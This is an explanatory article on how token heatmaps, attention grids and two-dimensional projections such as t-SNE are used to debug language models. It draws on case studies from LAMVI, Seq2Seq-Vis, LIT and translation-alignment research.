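# Heatmaps and t-SNE Plots for Debugging Language Models: What They Can and Cannot Reveal

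## Token heatmaps, two-dimensional projections and the errors they are used to find

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It does this with a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and produces thousands more numbers for every word along the way. These are hard to interpret as raw lists, so researchers draw them. A token heatmap colours each word of a text, or each cell of a grid, by one of the numbers. A two-dimensional projection turns the long lists of numbers that represent words or sentences into dots on a flat map, where nearby dots should have something in common. Belinkov and Glass (2018) recount in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that Jeffrey Elman was already drawing the inner values of small language networks, and clustering words by them, around 1990.

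People use token heatmaps and two-dimensional projections to debug language models, which means finding out why a model gives wrong outputs, or right outputs for bad reasons. How well this works depends on which quantity the picture shows and on the kind of error.

### One sentence through a model

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used the sentence "I hate the movie" to demonstrate heatmaps of text, with networks of an older type. Current models are transformers, mostly of the decoder-only kind that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as standard for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full mathematics.

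Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there would probably be four. The model has a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's embedding. At this point, "hate" has the same embedding in every sentence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total at a given layer is that token's hidden state. One part of each layer processes every position separately. The other part, attention, carries information between positions, so the vector for "movie" can come to contain information about "hate".

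Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. From each hidden state, a head computes a query vector q and a key vector k, both of length d. To update position i, it compares the query there with the key at every available position j:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The result aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, which lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one position sum to 1. In an invented example, if the scaled comparisons at "movie" are 1, 3, 0 and 2 for the four tokens in order, the attention weights are 0.09, 0.64, 0.03 and 0.24. The head then transforms the vector at each position with another learned matrix, multiplies each transformed vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. In a decoder-only model, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the weight of "I", the first token, on itself is always 1.

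After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A sentiment classifier ends the same way, but it scores "positive" and "negative" instead of the tokens in a vocabulary.

### What the colour stands for

A heatmap of this sentence could colour three quite different numbers, and captions do not always make clear which.

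A heatmap can also show an activation, meaning a single value inside the network. Belinkov and Glass reproduce a heatmap of one such value in red and blue, and the colours follow the position of each word in its sentence. This is good evidence about what the network computed but weak evidence about what it used. In one translation system they discuss, a separate classifier could recover the tense of a sentence from the system's vectors about 90% of the time, yet the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time, so some of the tense information in the vectors did not reach the translations.

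A heatmap can colour cells by attention weight. The classic example is a grid from an early neural translation system, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The largest weights run down the diagonal until "European Economic Area", where they reverse because French puts those words in the opposite order. However, each weight multiplies a vector, and the vector's length also matters. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a large weight on a short vector can contribute less than a small weight on a long one. Anyone who prints a single attention pattern has also chosen it from many. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, counts 384 separate patterns for one input to BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with 24 layers of 16 heads each.

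The heatmap could instead show a saliency score, which estimates how much one particular output depends on each token. The score is computed after the output, either from how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's embedding or from how the output changes when the token is removed. When Li and colleagues computed saliency for "I hate the movie", "hate" had the highest score in all three of their networks. Saliency is the only one of the three quantities that concerns the output directly, though it is an estimate.

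So three heatmaps of one sentence can disagree without a mistake in any of them.

### Flattening vectors into a map

Embeddings and hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so projecting them onto a two-dimensional page loses information. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and its users can calculate how much of the variation remains. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours from the full space, not to preserve overall distances.

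PCA can produce a very different plot of text from t-SNE or UMAP. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, projected 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia after a language model had turned each one into 768 numbers. The first two PCA axes captured 6.6% of the variance, and the plot showed no clear clusters. t-SNE and UMAP produced clear clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics, with UMAP separating the larger groups more sharply. However, the gap between two clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP plot is no guide to how far apart they are in the full space. PCA plots can also mislead, because two dots that overlap may lie far apart along an axis that the plot leaves out.

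Odd-looking plots are often useful for debugging. De Bodt and colleagues mention strangely elongated clouds of points that appear when someone has left the sample number in the data as if it were a measurement.

### Where errors come from

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts errors by whether the defect enters through the training data, the model, or the input at test time. The paper studies image classifiers, but its scheme applies fairly well to language too.

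**Errors in the data.** The simplest error is a wrong label, such as "positive" on a review that reads "I hate the movie". *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average of 3.4% wrong labels across the test sets of ten popular datasets, including Amazon Reviews, and adds that training sets may be worse because people check them less. Wrong labels can also make good models look worse than they are. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three language models scored markedly lower against the original labels of stance and hate-speech data than against corrected ones.

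A shortcut is a rule that predicts the right answers in the training data but isn't the task the model is meant to learn. It is harder to spot because every label may be correct. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created one by training the open model OLMo-2 further on simple facts, with a separate sentence pattern for each type of fact. The largest version they trained then completed 94% of facts phrased in the expected pattern, but only 40% of facts phrased in a pattern from another type. Swapping key words for their opposites lowered the 94% only to 93%. In one example, the model still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?". In the controlled test, however, such nonsense produced the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time, depending on the size of the model.

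**Errors in the model** occur when the data are fine but the weights, or the code that sets them, are wrong. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of code that accidentally resets trained weights to their starting values. A language model can end up in a similar state when a loading routine silently skips some of its weights. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models, guards against this by filling every weight with an invalid value before loading, so that any skipped weight is easy to spot.

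Their other cases show that such errors can be easy to miss. A run of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began from bad initial values because the loading code had swapped the rows and columns of certain matrices. The matrices were square, so checking their shape could not reveal the mistake. The loss, which measures prediction error, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but then fell as it does in a healthy run. In another case, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was too small for the number format. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed stayed the same. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a coding mistake made the updates to some weights eight times the correct size. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found across five models, 32 were silent errors like these. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks*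 (2025) describes similar faults from user reports, including uninitialised weights and inconsistent learning-rate updates.

**Errors at test time.** A sound model can still fail when its input is in the wrong format. Chat models are trained with a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's turn from the reply, and running one with a different template gives it text in a format absent from its training. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists misconfigured chat templates among the causes of silent errors in two popular programs for running language models. A model can also fail when its input is correctly formatted but unfamiliar. Shaib and colleagues report that OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter version judged the sentiment of tweets with 85% accuracy when prompts took the usual form for that task, and with 48% accuracy when they took the form usual for a different task.

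That last failure could equally be classed as a shortcut, since the unfamiliar prompt only exposes what the model had learned from its data. Other errors don't fit neatly into any category. During the training of GLM-5.3-Flash, the code connecting the conversations to the network left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model got no practice in stopping. The error was in that code, while the conversations and the network were fine. Because some errors fit more than one category and others fit none, the categories work best as a list of places to look for errors.

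### Suspecting, locating and proving an error

These are separate achievements, and a picture that is good enough for one may be useless for the next.

Suspecting an error takes less evidence than locating or proving its cause. Vig gave the small version of GPT-2 two prompts about a doctor and a nurse that differed only in a pronoun. The continuations implied that "she" was the nurse and "he" the doctor. An attention heatmap then showed a head that linked each pronoun to its stereotyped noun. Vig concluded that the model may encode gender bias, but the generated text had already given grounds for that suspicion. The heatmap added a candidate location, one head among many. Proving that this head was responsible would have required altering it and checking whether the continuations changed, which the tool could not yet do.

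Locating an error reliably takes something to compare with. A bug in the program vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30% with no warning, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. The method of Gu and colleagues for such cases is to run the same prompt through the suspect program and through a trusted one, then compare activations component by component. For each component they compute

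R = ‖suspect output − exact output‖ / ‖trusted output − exact output‖

where the exact output comes from the trusted program at full numerical precision. (The denominator also has a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Dividing in this way allows for ordinary rounding error. The first component at which R rises and stays high is the likely culprit, and on a benchmark of real errors the first diagnosis was right 80% of the time. These are the same activations that a heatmap would colour. The gain comes from the trusted copy, because a heatmap of the faulty program alone gives a reader no way to tell a wrong value from an unusual one.

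To confirm the cause of a failure, Wen and colleagues change only the suspected cause and rerun the job. De Bodt and colleagues likewise advise researchers to treat a pattern in a projection as a hypothesis and test it independently, since the projection itself may have produced it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Saliency heatmaps and many attention heatmaps are also presented with the claim that the coloured words explain the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused properties of an explanation: plausibility, meaning that it convinces people, and faithfulness, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

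A hypothetical heatmap could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who saw it would trust the output when the highlights looked sensible, distrust it when they looked silly, and make better decisions as a result. But the highlighted tokens would have had no part in any output, so neither user satisfaction nor user success can establish that a heatmap is faithful to the model.

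The distinction between faithful and plausible heatmaps matters even more in debugging. If a sentiment classifier relies on a film's title, a faithful heatmap will highlight the title, which looks wrong but reveals the fault. A plausible heatmap that highlights a sentiment word such as "hate" would hide it.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that one can test by erasing tokens. If the heatmap is faithful, removing the highlighted tokens should change the output and removing the pale ones should not. Li and colleagues had in effect already run such a test on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Their simplest network classified the sentence as very negative, although its saliency heatmap highlighted the second clause and gave almost no weight to "I hate the movie". Given only the second clause, the network confidently classified it as positive. The heatmap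 was badly unfaithful for that sentence, because the pale words had determined the classification.

One failure of this kind is not enough reason to reject a whole method. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, and argue for assessing how faithful a method is on a given task or type of input. Faithfulness is still difficult to measure. Erasure assumes that each word contributes independently, which is often untrue in language, and other tests rest on other assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, with results that can vary across tasks and models.

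*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a minimum standard that a check must be capable of refuting the explanation. The randomisation test meets this standard. It replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and redraws the heatmap. If the heatmap stays the same, it did not depend on what the model had learned, and it could not have helped anyone find weights that a bug had reset.

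## Two visual debugging tools, for word embeddings and for translation

Developers who debug a model visually rarely rely on one picture. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers built programs that put several heatmaps and projections on one screen and let the user change a setting or a word and run the model again. Two examples are LAMVI, for word embeddings, and Seq2Seq-Vis, for translation. Both predate today's large language models, but the papers describing them explain which pattern should make a developer suspect which fault.

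### LAMVI: watching word vectors form

*Visual Tools for Debugging Neural Language Models* (Rong and Adar, 2016) introduced LAMVI (Language Model Visual Inspector), a tool for debugging word2vec. Word2vec, a small neural network from 2013 with one hidden layer, learns an embedding for every word in a text. People usually train it to get these embeddings.

Skip-gram, the variant that LAMVI supports, goes through a text word by word and learns to predict the words nearby. How far "nearby" reaches is a setting, the context window. Each word has two vectors, one for its role as the current word and one for its role as a neighbour. If v is the vector of the current word and u is the vector of a word that really occurs near it, training tries to reduce the error

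E = −log σ(u·v) − Σₖ log σ(−uₖ·v)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the vectors uₖ belong to a few words that the program picks at random as wrong answers. The first term shrinks as u and v point in more similar directions, falling from 0.69 when u·v is 0 to 0.05 when u·v is 3. The second term pushes v away from the vectors of the random words. After training on many sentences, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so a word's nearest neighbours should be related to it.

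When a word's neighbours are wrong, the text may contain too little evidence about the word, or the training settings may be wrong. Rong and Adar designed LAMVI for these two problems. The developer needs to know roughly what the right neighbours are before using it. They enter a query word, choose other words to watch, and start training.

A chart then shows how each watched word's rank among the query's neighbours changes. In one run on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, "listened" rose to the top of the ranking for "looked" and stayed there, as a good match should.

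A heatmap shows the query word's vector, with one coloured cell for each component. According to Rong and Adar, if the settings are right, the cells typically start in random colours. A few then turn dark (values near −1 or 1), most fade as their values approach 0, and the colours settle. With a bad learning rate, the components may instead grow without limit.

| Pattern during training | What Rong and Adar suspect |
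|---|---|
| An expected word settles at a low rank | Too few relevant training examples |
| An unexpected word settles at a high rank | Too much noise in the training text |
| The ranks of several words keep swinging | Learning rate, the way it declines, or noise |
| The heatmap does not settle into a few dark and many pale cells | Learning rate, initial values, or an error in the code |

These are rules of thumb, and Rong and Adar do not report planting a known fault and checking whether anyone could recognise it from the colours. The last row of the table allows three quite different causes. They also warn that the heatmap may lead users to "spot a pattern that isn't there". The cells are arranged in a rectangular grid to save space and make patterns easier to see, but a cell's position has no meaning. A patch of dark cells in one corner, for example, results only from how the program numbered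 the components.

LAMVI also has a PCA plot of the query word, its nearest neighbours and the watched words. The user can colour good and bad candidates differently and watch the points move during training. Rong and Adar suggest that interesting clusters might appear, but they don't link any particular fault to the plot.

In the remaining view, LAMVI lists the training sentences that pushed the query word's vector hardest. It measures each push by the length of the gradient, ‖∂E/∂v‖, which it records each time the query word occurs with a neighbour. A developer who reads these sentences might notice that "mr. darcy" should be a single unit so that the model can tell it from "mrs. darcy". The ranking is rough because a gradient's length leaves out its direction, so a sentence can rank high even if later sentences pushed the vector back. Rong and Adar acknowledge that their measure of influence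 has many limitations.

Their main example of a debugging session is invented. A developer named Alice trains word2vec on *Pride and Prejudice* and expects "husband" to be the nearest neighbour of "wife", but "engagement" and "marriage" rank higher. She inspects the vectors, then the context words that contributed most to the unwanted neighbours. Many of these words are farther from "wife" in the text than the context words that contributed to "husband". Alice therefore reduces the context window and retrains the model, and "husband" rises to first place and stays there.

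The sentence list gave Alice a reason to suspect the window, and she tested that suspicion by retraining with a narrower one. Word2vec starts from random values, and with a text as short as one novel the ranks might shift a little on any new run, so in practice she should also have retrained with the window unchanged. A narrower window also affects every other word. Rong and Adar warn that a developer can overfit the model to a few chosen words, and they recommend checking it on a benchmark as well.

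Rong and Adar won a best paper award for LAMVI at a 2016 workshop on visualisation for deep learning. However, they described it as work in progress and reported no user tests. The program ran in a web browser and could handle only a small text and vocabulary.

### What changed in LAMVI-2

*LAMVI-2* (Rong, Luckson and Adar, 2018) drew on the researchers' experience with LAMVI and an earlier teaching tool. They had found that students cared less about the individual numbers in a word's vector than about which words were close to each other. LAMVI's users also kept changing settings and retraining, and soon lost track of how previous versions had behaved.

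The main heatmap in LAMVI-2 therefore has one row for each trained model and one column for each word, and the colour shows the word's distance from the query. If a column is all one colour, the models agree about that word. LAMVI-2 also has a t-SNE plot, which by default includes only the query word, its nearest neighbours and any words the user has labelled. In a plot of the whole vocabulary, more words would appear side by side merely because of the projection. Rong and colleagues still caution that such plots can lead to "tea leaf reading".

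This time they ran a user study, in which 12 graduate students chose word2vec settings to produce useful vectors for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. One group used LAMVI-2, and the other typed commands and read the scores. On the test set, the models chosen with LAMVI-2 averaged 81.0% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for the other group's models and 74.5% for a random baseline.

That is weak evidence that the pictures help. The groups were tiny, and the paper gives no significance test for the difference between them. Participants also relied heavily on a LAMVI-2 chart that linked every setting to the resulting scores, so the heatmap and the t-SNE plot may have contributed little to the result. One participant did describe a clear use for the heatmap. After increasing the influence of vectors pretrained on Wikipedia, the participant saw the colours change all over, suspected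 a problem and undid the change.

### Seq2Seq-Vis: one mistranslation, five suspects

A translation system has more places for an error to arise than word2vec. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, built their tool for sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another, and divided the process into five stages:

1. The encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a vector that also reflects the words around it.
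2. The decoder does the same for the translation so far, using only the words already produced.
3. Attention compares the decoder's current vector with the encoder's vectors and gives each source word a weight.
4. Prediction combines the decoder's vector with the weighted source vectors and assigns a probability to every possible next word.
5. Beam search keeps the K most probable partial translations at each step, extends all of them, and finally picks the one with the best overall score.

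Their main case study starts with the German sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets." The model translated it as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out "dunkel" ("dark"). An analyst then checks the stages one at a time.

The encoder's vector for "dunkel" is a list of numbers that people can't interpret directly, so Seq2Seq-Vis compares it with vectors stored from 50,000 training sentences and displays the 20 most similar, each with its sentence. Most of them came from uses of "dunkel" or related words, so the encoder seemed to be working.

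The analyst looked up the neighbours of the decoder's vectors at "gets" and "streets". In the training sentences this lookup returned, the next word was often "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so the decoder was in a suitable state to produce the missing word.

Attention also looked right. A thick line, indicating a high attention weight, connected the step after "gets" to "dunkel", although a high weight does not prove that the model used the word.

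At the prediction stage, "to" was slightly more probable than "dark". Beam search is partly meant to recover from poor local choices, so a near tie like this need not spoil a translation, but the search tree showed that the search had never explored "dark". The continuations of all the partial translations compete for the same K places, so even a strong candidate at one position can drop out. Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was too narrow a beam.

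### Changing a word and running the model again

Up to this point, the analyst had only looked at the model. The analyst then clicked "dark" in the list of probable next words, which forced the model to use that word at that position and continue on its own from there. The model produced the correct translation.

This what-if edit is better evidence than any of the five pictures because it could have failed. If the model had produced nonsense after "dark", the problem would have gone beyond one lost word. Instead, the model finished the sentence correctly once it had the right word.

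However, the edit doesn't fully separate a search error from a prediction error, since forcing a word overrides both stages. To separate them, the analyst would have to widen the beam without forcing any words and see whether "dark" appeared. It would also help to compare the total probabilities of the two translations. If the wrong one had the higher total, a more thorough search would not fix the error. Strobelt and colleagues state that "dark" leads to the more probable sentence and that a larger K would probably have found it, but their case study ends after they force the word.

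Seq2Seq-Vis also lets users replace a word in the source sentence, type a different start to the translation, or overwrite the attention weights. One example model, which converts dates to a standard format, divided its attention between an 8 and a 9 for the last digits of a year. A user can shift the weight to one of them and see whether the output changes.

Edits can have side effects, which makes some results harder to interpret. In a news summarisation model, changing "for" to "on" in a summary about a joint front against terrorism caused the model to add "on world leaders", which kept the sentence grammatical but changed its content.

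### What the projection of hidden states added

Seq2Seq-Vis also projects the encoder's and decoder's hidden states onto a plane, with t-SNE or another method, and joins the points for one sentence into a path. In the "dunkel" case, the points for "gets" and "streets" lay close together, which helped the analyst notice two places where "dark" would have fitted. The lists of neighbours gave stronger evidence about the decoder. The tool finds neighbours using the full vectors, so distortions in the projection can't affect the lists.

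The date model was a useful check on the paths because it is easy to work out where they should differ. The paths for "March 21, 2000" and "May 21, 2000", drawn using a custom projection with position in the sentence on one axis, were similar before and after the letters that distinguish the months and clearly separated around those letters. After "Ma", the nearest training examples were almost evenly split between March and May, as they should be.

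The paths also suggested why an undertrained English-German model wrote "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart", a repetition that was obvious from the text alone. The decoder's state returned to nearly the same place after each new word, which would make the model likely to repeat its choices. Forcing a different word can end the loop, but that doesn't show that the explanation is right. Strobelt and colleagues left open how to prevent such loops.

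Like the first LAMVI paper, the paper on Seq2Seq-Vis reports no controlled study with users. Experts in machine learning and visualisation did discuss prototypes at regular meetings and rejected line charts of the hidden states as too noisy. Two months after the release, the project had 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. Those figures show some interest in the tool, but not whether it helped anyone find a bug.

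### The Language Interpretability Tool

Google researchers later combined many of these views in one program, LIT, described in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020). LIT has saliency and attention heatmaps, PCA and UMAP plots, accuracy tables, and an editor for changing examples and comparing the results side by side. It is meant for evaluating models, so it does not replace LAMVI's view of training in progress. In 2020 it could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

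In Tenney and colleagues' first case study, a sentiment classifier correctly labelled all 56 test sentences that contained "not". To see whether it handled negation, they examined the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Saliency heatmaps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the classifier's output strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive. Both highlighted words therefore mattered, but the edits didn't test whether the unhighlighted words were unimportant, which is the other half of the erasure test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

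In another case study, a model called T5 had written a news summary with the faulty phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". Tenney and colleagues roughly followed the approach of Seq2Seq-Vis and retrieved the 25 training examples whose vectors were closest to the model's own. These examples contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. Such examples plausibly made the faulty phrase more likely, but the case study did not test this, which would have required retraining the model without them.

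With large language models, the natural edit is to rewrite the prompt. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) added a saliency heatmap to LIT that can colour whole sentences or paragraphs as well as tokens. They say that most saliency methods do not causally predict what a model will do, and they treat the heatmap as a guide to where to look.

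In one illustration, a developer uses Google's Gemma model to recommend dishes. The model recommends a quiche as "worth trying" to a customer who can't eat eggs. The heatmap for that recommendation highlights a line from one of the prompt's three worked examples, about an onion soup containing onions, which the customer in that example dislikes. That line is correct, but the next one recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copy-and-paste error. The developer corrects the example and runs the prompt again to check the fix. Carefully proofreading the three examples would also have found the error, but a heatmap could save much more time in a prompt that runs to several pages.

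A second example shows why the rerun is necessary. Gemma had set up a school maths problem with the right numbers but miscalculated the answer. The heatmap was spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt, so the developer suspected that the calculation notes were a distraction and removed them. The new heatmap was concentrated on the relevant numbers, as the developer had hoped, but the answer was still wrong, which the developer would have missed by checking only the heatmap.

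LIT is still available, though new releases have stopped for now. The latest version, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), came out on 20 December 2024. When that version was almost two years old, Ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* page listed 6,641 downloads in the previous month. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page on GitHub still describes the project as under active development by a small team. According to PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page, the "L" now stands for "Learning", and the program also supports images and tabular data. A release in October 2024 extended its prompt debugging on Google Cloud to models such as Gemini and Llama, according to the SourceForge notes (2024).

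## Attention heatmaps in translation and text classification

In the "dunkel" case, the analyst using Seq2Seq-Vis took a thick attention line as a sign that attention was working. Researchers have read attention this way since the first translation system with attention, and starting in 2017, several groups tested whether this reading is justified.

### The alignment grid

Early neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a separate vector hⱼ for every source word. Two recurrent networks produce these vectors by processing the sentence one word at a time, in opposite directions. Each hⱼ therefore contains information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the words around position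 j.

To produce output word i, the decoder scores every hⱼ against its current hidden state sᵢ₋₁. A small network, trained jointly with the rest of the model, computes these scores, whereas a transformer would use queries and keys. The model converts the scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ and uses the weighted sum of the source vectors to choose the word.

The alignment grid shows these weights, with a row for each output word, a column for each source word, and brighter cells for larger weights.

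The labels on the grid are slightly misleading. Row i is labelled with output word i, although the system computes that row's weights before choosing the word. The weights in column j, labelled with source word j, apply to a vector that also contains information about the neighbouring words.

Bahdanau and colleagues printed four such grids for English-French translation, the one with "European Economic Area" and three for randomly selected test sentences. In all four, the bright cells were mostly along the diagonal. In one of the three randomly selected sentences, "the man" became "l'homme", and the row for "l'" was bright at both "the" and "man". That makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

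Bahdanau and colleagues judged the grids by eye. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, they showed that the grids were plausible, but not whether they were faithful. The grids looked like evidence of correct learning because they resembled what a bilingual person would draw, even though the system had trained only on pairs of sentences, with no information about which words correspond. The system also translated far better than a comparable network without attention, scoring 26.75 against 17.82 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

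### A grid that was off by one word

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced judgement by eye with a count, using a program called fast-align as a separate source of alignments. Li (2022) explains in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* that statistical word aligners learn from a large collection of translated sentences without hand-labelled examples. They estimate which words translate which, use those estimates to find the likeliest alignments, and then use the alignments to improve the estimates.

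Koehn and Knowles took translation systems that the University of Edinburgh had built for a 2016 competition, ran fast-align on each system's input and output, and compared the result with the attention weights. They report two percentages:

- **Match** is the share of output words for which the largest attention weight falls on the source word that fast-align chose. If fast-align chose several source words, they must be the ones with the largest weights.
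- **Probability** is the total attention weight on the source words that fast-align chose, averaged over the output words.

Suppose the row for "house" has a weight of 0.4 on "Haus" and 0.3 on each of two other words. The row counts as a full match but adds only 0.4 to the probability.

| Direction | Match | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
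| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

Five directions agree with fast-align fairly well. They could hardly reach 100% agreement, since fast-align makes mistakes too. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, measured its error rate at 28.4% on hand-aligned German-English sentences.

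German to English is the exception. Koehn and Knowles's example grid for this pair shows a clear pattern of strong weights, but they all appear to be off by one position. Koehn and Knowles had seen equally large divergences with other training data, so the problem was not limited to a single run.

### Was the shift a bug?

Not as far as translation goes. The German-English system translated well, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift.

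Later work suggests two explanations, one of which is timing. When the system computes row i, the last word it has written is word i−1. If the decoder's state mostly reflects that word, the bright cell in row i will fall on the source of word i−1, and the whole grid will look shifted. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, tried reading the weights for each word one step later, after the word had become the decoder's input. The German-to-English alignment error fell from 33.3% to 20.9%. They changed only which layer and which row they read, without retraining the model. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) describes a network that attends to the sources of both the previous word and the word being written. While the model was writing "student" after "a", earlier layers gave large weights to "ein", the source of "a", and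 later layers gave them to "Schüler", the source of "student".

Those were transformers, but Koehn and Knowles studied recurrent networks, so timing is only a possible explanation of their result. It also doesn't explain why the other five directions looked normal. The language pair alone can't be responsible either, because other researchers trained a recurrent German-English system in the same year, and its alignment error was 37%, too low for a grid that is shifted throughout.

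The other explanation is that the vector at the attended position also carries information about the neighbouring word. *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports the same one-word shift for English to Vietnamese and argues that it is "not a problem per se". The decoder can attend to any position whose vector holds the information it needs. The encoder mixes neighbouring words, so the vector labelled "Deutsche" may well contain enough about "Telekom" to translate it. One could test this by overwriting the vectors for "Deutsche" and "Telekom" in turn and checking which change affects the output word. Koehn and Knowles report no such experiment.

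The shift did become a bug once another program relied on the attention weights. Translation systems of that period had small vocabularies and wrote a placeholder for any word outside them. The program then replaced each placeholder with the source word that had the largest attention weight. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), this step added 2.1 BLEU points for German-to-English translation. When the grid is shifted, the step copies the wrong words. In the Vietnamese example, it inserted "But Deutsche" where the sentence needed "Deutsche Telekom".

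*Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* corrected the shift by adding a small network that helps predict each output word from the attention-weighted embeddings of the source words. Because an embedding contains no information about neighbouring words, this network is useful only if the attention weight falls on the right word. With the network added, the heatmap showed the weights on the correct source words, and the copying step copied "Deutsche Telekom". However, the BLEU score for English to Vietnamese rose only from 26.8 to 27.0, which suggests that the shift had done little harm to the rest of the translation.

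So a developer who saw the German-English grid could safely conclude that the system should not use attention weights to choose which words to copy, but not that the translations were bad or that the training code had an error. A tidy diagonal would be equally weak evidence that the translations were good or the code was correct. In the "dunkel" case, for example, attention pointed at the right word and the translation still left it out.

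### When attention leaves the aligned word

The one-word shift is an extreme case, but smaller departures from alignment are common. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) asked whether these departures are mistakes. They trained two recurrent German-English systems with different forms of attention and compared the attention weights with hand-made alignments for 508 sentence pairs. At first sight, good alignment and good translation went together, since the system with the higher BLEU score (27.2 against 23.9) also had the lower alignment error (37% against 60%).

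When they sorted the better system's output by part of speech, they found that an average of 68% of the attention for a noun fell on the aligned source words, compared with 49% for a verb. Yet the system predicted verbs better than nouns, which suggests that attention to other words was not a mistake. For verbs, much of that attention went to adverbs (including "not"), auxiliaries, subjects and objects, all of which can affect the right form or choice of verb.

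Poor alignment went with poor prediction more often for nouns than for verbs, so a developer can treat a scattered row in the heatmap as some reason to check a noun but very little reason to check a verb. This is a correlation, and verbs might be easier to predict for unrelated reasons, such as the English words already written leaving fewer options.

Attention grids are harder to interpret in transformers because every head in every layer produces its own. When Zenkel and colleagues averaged the attention weights of a German-English transformer over all its heads and layers, the alignment error was 66.5%, compared with 21.0% for GIZA++, an older statistical aligner. Chen and colleagues got their 20.9% error from the third of six layers. The same method gave 81.5% on the sixth layer and 54.7% on an average of all six. Someone who looked only at the sixth layer could wrongly conclude that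 the model had not learned which words correspond.

Even weights in an obviously wrong place can be informative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that many output words in a transformer put most of their weight on the final full stop or the marker that ends the source sentence. In one example, "gentlemen" did so after the decoder already had "ladies and". Usually one of these two tokens had a vector of almost zero length, so a large weight on it brought in almost nothing from the source. (Heavy attention to the first token in decoder-only models has a similar explanation.)

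Ferrando and Costa-jussà checked this by adding a little noise to the embeddings of either the source or the translation so far and measuring how much the probability of the next word varied. "Gentlemen" did depend heavily on the translation so far. A heatmap that multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to makes such cases easier to spot. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, this correction lowered the best layer's alignment error from 29.8% to 25.0%.

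### Different heatmap, same prediction

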